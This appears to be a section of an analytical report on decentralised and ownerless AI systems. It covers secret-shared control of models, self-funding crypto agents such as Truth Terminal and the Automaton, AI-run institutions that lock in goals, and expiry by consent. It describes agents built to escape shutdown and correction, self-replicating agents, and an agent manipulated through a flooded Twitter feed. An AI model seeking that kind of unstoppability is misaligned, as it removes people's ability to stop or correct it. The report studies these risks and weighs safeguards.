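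The criticism of central control is the stronger half of this case. The June order against Claude Fable 5 showed how much one government can decide, and a developer's interests can differ from the public's. But Goertzel's argument against a pause also counts against decentralisation. If powerful AI no longer needs data centres that anyone can watch, inspectors can't verify a pause, and nobody can reliably stop a decentralised system that goes wrong either.

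Goertzel concedes another weakness: someone might copy part of the network and retrain it for harmful purposes. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, proposes a defence called "cryptographic laterality". It protects the part of the system that chooses the next step of reasoning, which Goertzel considers the hardest part to build:

1. The network splits this control knowledge into secret shares and spreads them across many nodes.
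2. When the system needs to choose a step, a group of nodes calculates the answer jointly, without any of them seeing the others' shares.
3. The calculation reveals only the chosen step, so the complete control knowledge never exists in readable form on one machine.
4. Riskier tasks need the agreement of a larger and more varied group, and the most dangerous also need human review.

Ordinary reasoning would run unencrypted to save time and money. Splitting the model among nodes resembles threshold custody, except that the nodes would never reassemble the model the way custodians eventually reassemble their key.

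Goertzel acknowledges several limits. An attacker could collect the system's answers over a long period and train an imitation on them. An authorised group could still misuse the system, and one person with many false identities could pose as a group. A single carelessly written log file might expose everything. The network would also be easier to copy in its early days, before it had built up much protected knowledge. The mathematics is at an early stage, and nobody has demonstrated the scheme on a capable AI system.

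### Who controls Pluralis-8B, and who would control its successors

| | Pluralis-8B during the run | A fully decentralised, unextractable successor |
|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it survive? | The loss of many contributors, but not of Pluralis; the saved weights last as long as somebody keeps them | The loss of any one company, as long as every stage keeps a working copy |
| Which central point of failure remains? | Pluralis | None by design, though faulty shared software or a fall in rewards could remove many nodes together |
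| Who can correct it? | Pluralis | The members, if they can agree and have a procedure for it |
| Who can stop it? | Pluralis, or a government with power over it | Nobody alone; most members might have to leave |

The Authorizer is Pluralis's most obvious weakness and also its best off-switch. Its credentials expire quickly, and other nodes reject anyone whose credential it has declined to renew. Pluralis plans to remove central coordination altogether, but it could instead share the power to renew credentials among five independent institutions and require three to approve each renewal, as in 3-of-5 threshold custody. Any three could then shut down the network by refusing to renew. This would work only while most members ran software that respected the credentials, but identifiable institutions would be responsible for stopping a dangerous model.

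## AI systems designed to run without an owner

Pluralis could have stopped the training of Pluralis-8B at any time by turning off its own machines. Some developers want to build AI systems that keep running after their makers lose interest, go bankrupt or die. They have begun with AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions such as posting messages or moving money. An agent that held its own funds could in principle pay for its own computing. Researchers have also asked whether much more advanced AI could run a whole institution and keep it pursuing the same goals for millions of years.

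### Agents that hold their own money

Anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it. Usually a person keeps the key. So that no person holds it, builders can put an agent's software and key in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The agent then pays for its computing in cryptocurrency, often renting it from a network of independently owned machines.

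For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed thirteen people with experience of such agents and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. Most interviewees were developers or founders, and the researchers found many of them through personal referrals. The study is therefore good evidence about why people build these agents, but not about how well the agents work.

The builders' main motive was distrust of other people. A human founder can sell a project's tokens and disappear, and a company can quietly change a program's rules. One developer said people trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Other interviewees valued resistance to censorship and a public record of every vote and payment. They also liked the idea that an agent could keep following an agreed policy after the people who wrote the policy had left. They suggested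 using agents to manage shared investments, hand out grants and moderate online organisations.

A public record can show that an agent paid a grant, but not whether the grant was a good idea. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly states that blockchains can supply payments and lasting records, but don't make an agent trustworthy or settle who is legally responsible for it.

Sealing the software doesn't prevent manipulation. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, attackers manipulated one agent without tampering with the chip. They filled its Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

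### How independent the existing agents are

The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became famous in 2024 as the first AI crypto millionaire. Hu and colleagues describe it as managing its own Twitter account and wallet. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, however, its maker, Andy Ayrey, describes choosing among possible continuations of its text. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, quotes Ayrey on managing the wallet and planning to transfer it to a legal entity. Telegrafi's *A guy who made millions from cryptocurrencies* adds that the chatbot uses a computer through a program Ayrey wrote.

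Daily Dot reported that Truth Terminal's fortune came from traders' donations and about $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Truth Terminal was more independent of its model supplier, because it used a version of Llama, whose weights Meta had already published.

In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil announced the Automaton, describing it as an agent that could earn money, improve itself and make copies of itself without human help. CryptoRank reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied that it was not sovereign at all because it ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies cut it off, an agent like this could have plenty of money but no model to run on until it found another supplier.

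Spore.fun went further in limiting its developers' control. One of them told Hu and colleagues that an agent ran entirely inside a sealed chip and that the developer could not get into its email or Twitter account. But the agent still needed Twitter to reach people, a network of machines to run on and a market for its tokens. The same developer's company also offers a system in which one person, a group or a vote can control an agent's updates, so someone may still be in charge of a sealed agent.

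Another interviewee said that most current agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it decides for itself what to do, but it lacks execution autonomy if an administrator can shut down its servers. Having a wallet does not give an agent either kind. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that most existing systems assist people, and that agents that fund their own operation are among the rarest.

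In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe four stages of independence for an AI agent. The agent starts as a tool that a human sponsor pays for. It then covers its own costs, later can survive losing any one host, and finally adapts to new conditions by itself. They know of no agent that has reached the last stage, but they consider it a near-term possibility.

Money is one obstacle. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting a chip to run a private copy of gpt-oss-120b, at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, would cost $420 a week. Buying answers from a company that hosts the model would be much cheaper, but the agent would then depend on that company or its competitors.

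They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this is probably less of an obstacle now. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything if it can make a profit in one narrow field.

### Responsibility and correction

If nobody can interfere with an agent, nobody can repair it either. Hu and colleagues call this a governance dilemma, because a kill switch would preserve the human control that builders wanted to remove, but without one, people may have no way to stop an agent that goes wrong. Even a successful shutdown is hard to verify, since another copy could start elsewhere. A fully independent agent would therefore lack shutdownability for much the same reason as the peer-to-peer networks that worry Kryś and colleagues.

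When an AI system without an owner causes harm, no one is obviously liable. Hu and colleagues write that responsibility could fall on the original developer, the owners of the machines, the people who hold the project's tokens, or possibly no one. One interviewee accepted responsibility for an agent because their team controlled whether it kept running. That view is sensible, but if courts adopted it, builders could reduce their liability by giving up control, which would be bad for victims.

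Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents limited legal personality, as companies have, so that a court could fine them or make them carry insurance. They warn that builders could use this to avoid liability, so they would still hold anyone who helps deploy an agent or profits from it partly liable. They also suggest freezing a harmful agent's funds. This may not work, because they say nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. A deposit with an insurer before launch would be easier to collect, but an anonymous builder could launch without paying it.

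In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organisations, because agents can change identity or be replaced by new copies. This seems right, since a fine has little effect on a program that someone can restart under another name. Ayrey considered putting Truth Terminal's assets in a charitable trust, with a board to guide it. That would abandon the idea of an ownerless agent, but somebody would have a duty to correct it.

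Buterin objects more broadly to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, as quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He argues that this now produces worthless content that solves nobody's problems, but that with more powerful AI it could lead to an "irreversible anti-human outcome".

### Could an institution keep its goals for millions of years?

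In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider a far more durable kind of system. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, but they do not claim that anyone will build them.

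The writer Holden Karnofsky had earlier admitted, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, that this idea lacked an in-depth technical report. Finnveden and colleagues supply a detailed argument with five main steps:

1. **Store the goals digitally.** A written constitution can't answer questions about technologies its drafters never imagined. An AI system that had studied the founders' aims in detail could, and so could a digital copy of a founder's mind, if anyone learns to make one.
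2. **Compare many copies.** Computers can detect and correct small errors before they build up.
3. **Restore what is lost.** If an earthquake destroys one data centre, the institution rebuilds it from copies elsewhere. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.
4. **Use AI systems to carry the goals out.** Human officials have their own interests, and they age and die. AI systems that shared the institution's goals could do all its essential work and supervise one another.
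5. **Prevent interference.** An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could stop anyone from building a rival, acquiring weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space to escape its control.

They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and are less certain that AI systems would keep to the same goals.

### Correcting errors by vote

Suppose three copies of a stored instruction read 1011, 1001 and 1011. In the third position, two copies have a 1 and one has a 0, so a majority vote restores the 1. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies have an error in the same position. If each copy has a probability $p$ of an error there in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result is

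$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

With $p$ at 1%, that is about 0.03%. After each vote the institution overwrites any copy that disagrees, so isolated errors don't accumulate. If the majority is ever wrong, though, the repair spreads the mistake to every copy. For one digit, with a vote every year, the risks are:

| Copies | Wrong result in one year | At least one wrong result in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.996% |
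| 3 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

Real storage is far more reliable than this. Finnveden and colleagues also note that better error-correcting codes need much less extra space than whole copies. Keeping a file intact for a very long time is probably the easiest part of their proposal.

They would also use votes to decide what the goals require in a new situation. The institution would start several fresh copies of its original AI system, describe the situation differently to each, and let them discuss it. If each of five copies had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But copies with the same weights are likely to make the same mistakes. If all five misjudged exactly the same cases, their vote would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

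Törnberg likewise argues that agreement among today's agents may be weak evidence if they share a model or training data, and proposes using different operators and, where possible, different model families. Mixing models would be awkward for an institution devoted to one set of goals, since the models might interpret those goals differently.

### Where the argument could fail

Finnveden and colleagues accept that exact copies of a model's weights don't guarantee good behaviour in conditions the model has never met. An institution's AI systems would have to keep learning about the world, and the concepts behind their goals could shift as they learned. A system told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether digital copies of people can vote, a question the institution's founders may never have discussed.

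Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could keep resetting its AI systems to a tested state, and have copies that know less about a troubling new idea check those that know more. If the copies still disagreed, it could choose a safe but imperfect option, avoid the information that caused the trouble, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. These measures might well work, but giving up progress would be a terrible loss. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years partly because it would be compatible with complete stagnation.

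A flaw can also be present from the start, in which case error correction would preserve it along with everything else. One answer is that the institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem, which is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Human-level AI would be enough, its goals wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, and a dominant institution could spend years on testing without pressure from rivals.

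That is a fair reply to the claim that such an institution is impossible, but it is less reassuring to people who might have to live under a flawed one. Finnveden and colleagues concede that developers may not solve alignment in time, and expect misaligned AI systems would then probably end up ruling the world.

A software flaw could also bring the institution down through a common-cause failure. Among outside threats, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world that it couldn't cause in a decentralised one.

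Rivals are the most familiar threat. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before the Allies defeated it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past regimes fell because of foreign enemies, succession struggles, new technologies and revolts by their own supporters, and that an AI-run institution which already dominated the world could avoid all of these. The evidence on succession is mixed, since an analysis they cite by Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

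To show that dominance could last, they imagine one AI system watching each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. For eight billion people, that comes to

$$8 \times 10^9 \times \$10 \times 8{,}760 \approx \$700 \text{ trillion a year}$$

or about seven times the size of the world economy at the time. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and society much richer, and they think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

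Gaining such power is harder. The argument assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and let it defend itself. Rival governments seem unlikely to agree to that soon, though a country or company with a big enough lead in AI might create the institution without asking them.

### Keeping options open or fixing values

Finnveden and colleagues give several examples of goals that an institution could preserve, including keeping future decisions democratic and ensuring that people revere a particular religion. Institutions with these two goals might last equally long, but people under the democratic one could change almost everything else by voting, while those under the religious one could never drop the religion.

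A very stable institution is easiest to justify if it protects people's ability to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution resist all sources of change except accepted ones, such as votes or moral reflection. A few fixed rules, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, might help keep the future open.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that handing authority to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The decision rights have to be effective because a right to vote would be worth little if the AI systems also counted the votes, commanded the army and decided what voters could read.

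Much smaller systems raise the same issue. An agent that spends a large fund according to fixed rules may bind later generations to a dead person's wishes, while an agent that keeps an archive online leaves them free to use or ignore it.

### Expiry and renewal by consent

Builders can make a system stop by default. Spore.fun's developers added a rule that shuts down an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, the Automaton saves money when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero.

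Both rules make a system's survival depend on the market, which is a poor substitute for consent. A fraudulent system would keep running as long as it was profitable, while a useful one might shut down because it was free. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to cover its own costs may discover that illegal work pays better, so this form of expiry could encourage harm.

Expiry by consent would require people to approve a system's continued operation at regular intervals. Hu and colleagues call for safeguards that people can revoke or reverse, though they don't propose a timetable. Their interviewees suggested human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that could jointly freeze an agent. They also discuss a registry in which badly behaved agents lose privileges. Törnberg likewise wants authority over AI agents to depend on performance and remain open to appeal,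 with rules that people can revise as they learn.

Requiring renewal is attractive because the system shuts down if nobody acts. If its maker dies or loses interest, the people who want it to continue have to make the case for it, and nobody has to track it down and prove that it is harmful to stop it.

This brings back the human control that builders set out to remove, so they could object to it. But it need not make the system depend on one person again, which was their main complaint. Five institutions could share the decision under the same 3-of-5 rule as in threshold custody.

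Accidental expiry is a more practical problem. At the 90% availability assumed for custodians, 0.86% of votes would fail for lack of members. With a vote every year, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in fifty years is

$$1-(1-0.0086)^{50} \approx 35\%$$

A grace period that allowed a second, independent attempt would cut this to about 0.4%.

An expiry rule is also only as reliable as the software or host that enforces it. Anyone with the agent's code could remove the rule and launch a new copy, although people who ran the original would still know that their copy would stop.

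Consent to an AI-run institution would be meaningful only if people could refuse without the institution's help. They would need to control something it depends on, such as its chips or electricity. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could start with enough stability to last a few decades and gradually add more. The early renewals would then matter most, because people might have lost the power to refuse by the time of later ones.

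| | Existing agents | A fully independent agent | An AI-run institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which failures does it survive? | Few; losing a model supplier, host or social media account can stop it | The loss of its maker or any one host, while it can pay its bills | Local disasters and the deaths of its founders |
| Which central point of failure remains? | Its maker, its model supplier or a platform | None by design, though a shared software flaw or a loss of income could stop every copy | The original goals and any flaw its AI systems share |
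| Who can correct it? | Usually its maker | Nobody outside it, unless the design gives a group that power | Only people whom its goals allow to change it |
| Who can stop it? | Its maker, host or supplier, or a government with power over them | Nobody reliably, unless it needs consent to continue | Probably nobody once it is dominant, unless people still control something it needs |
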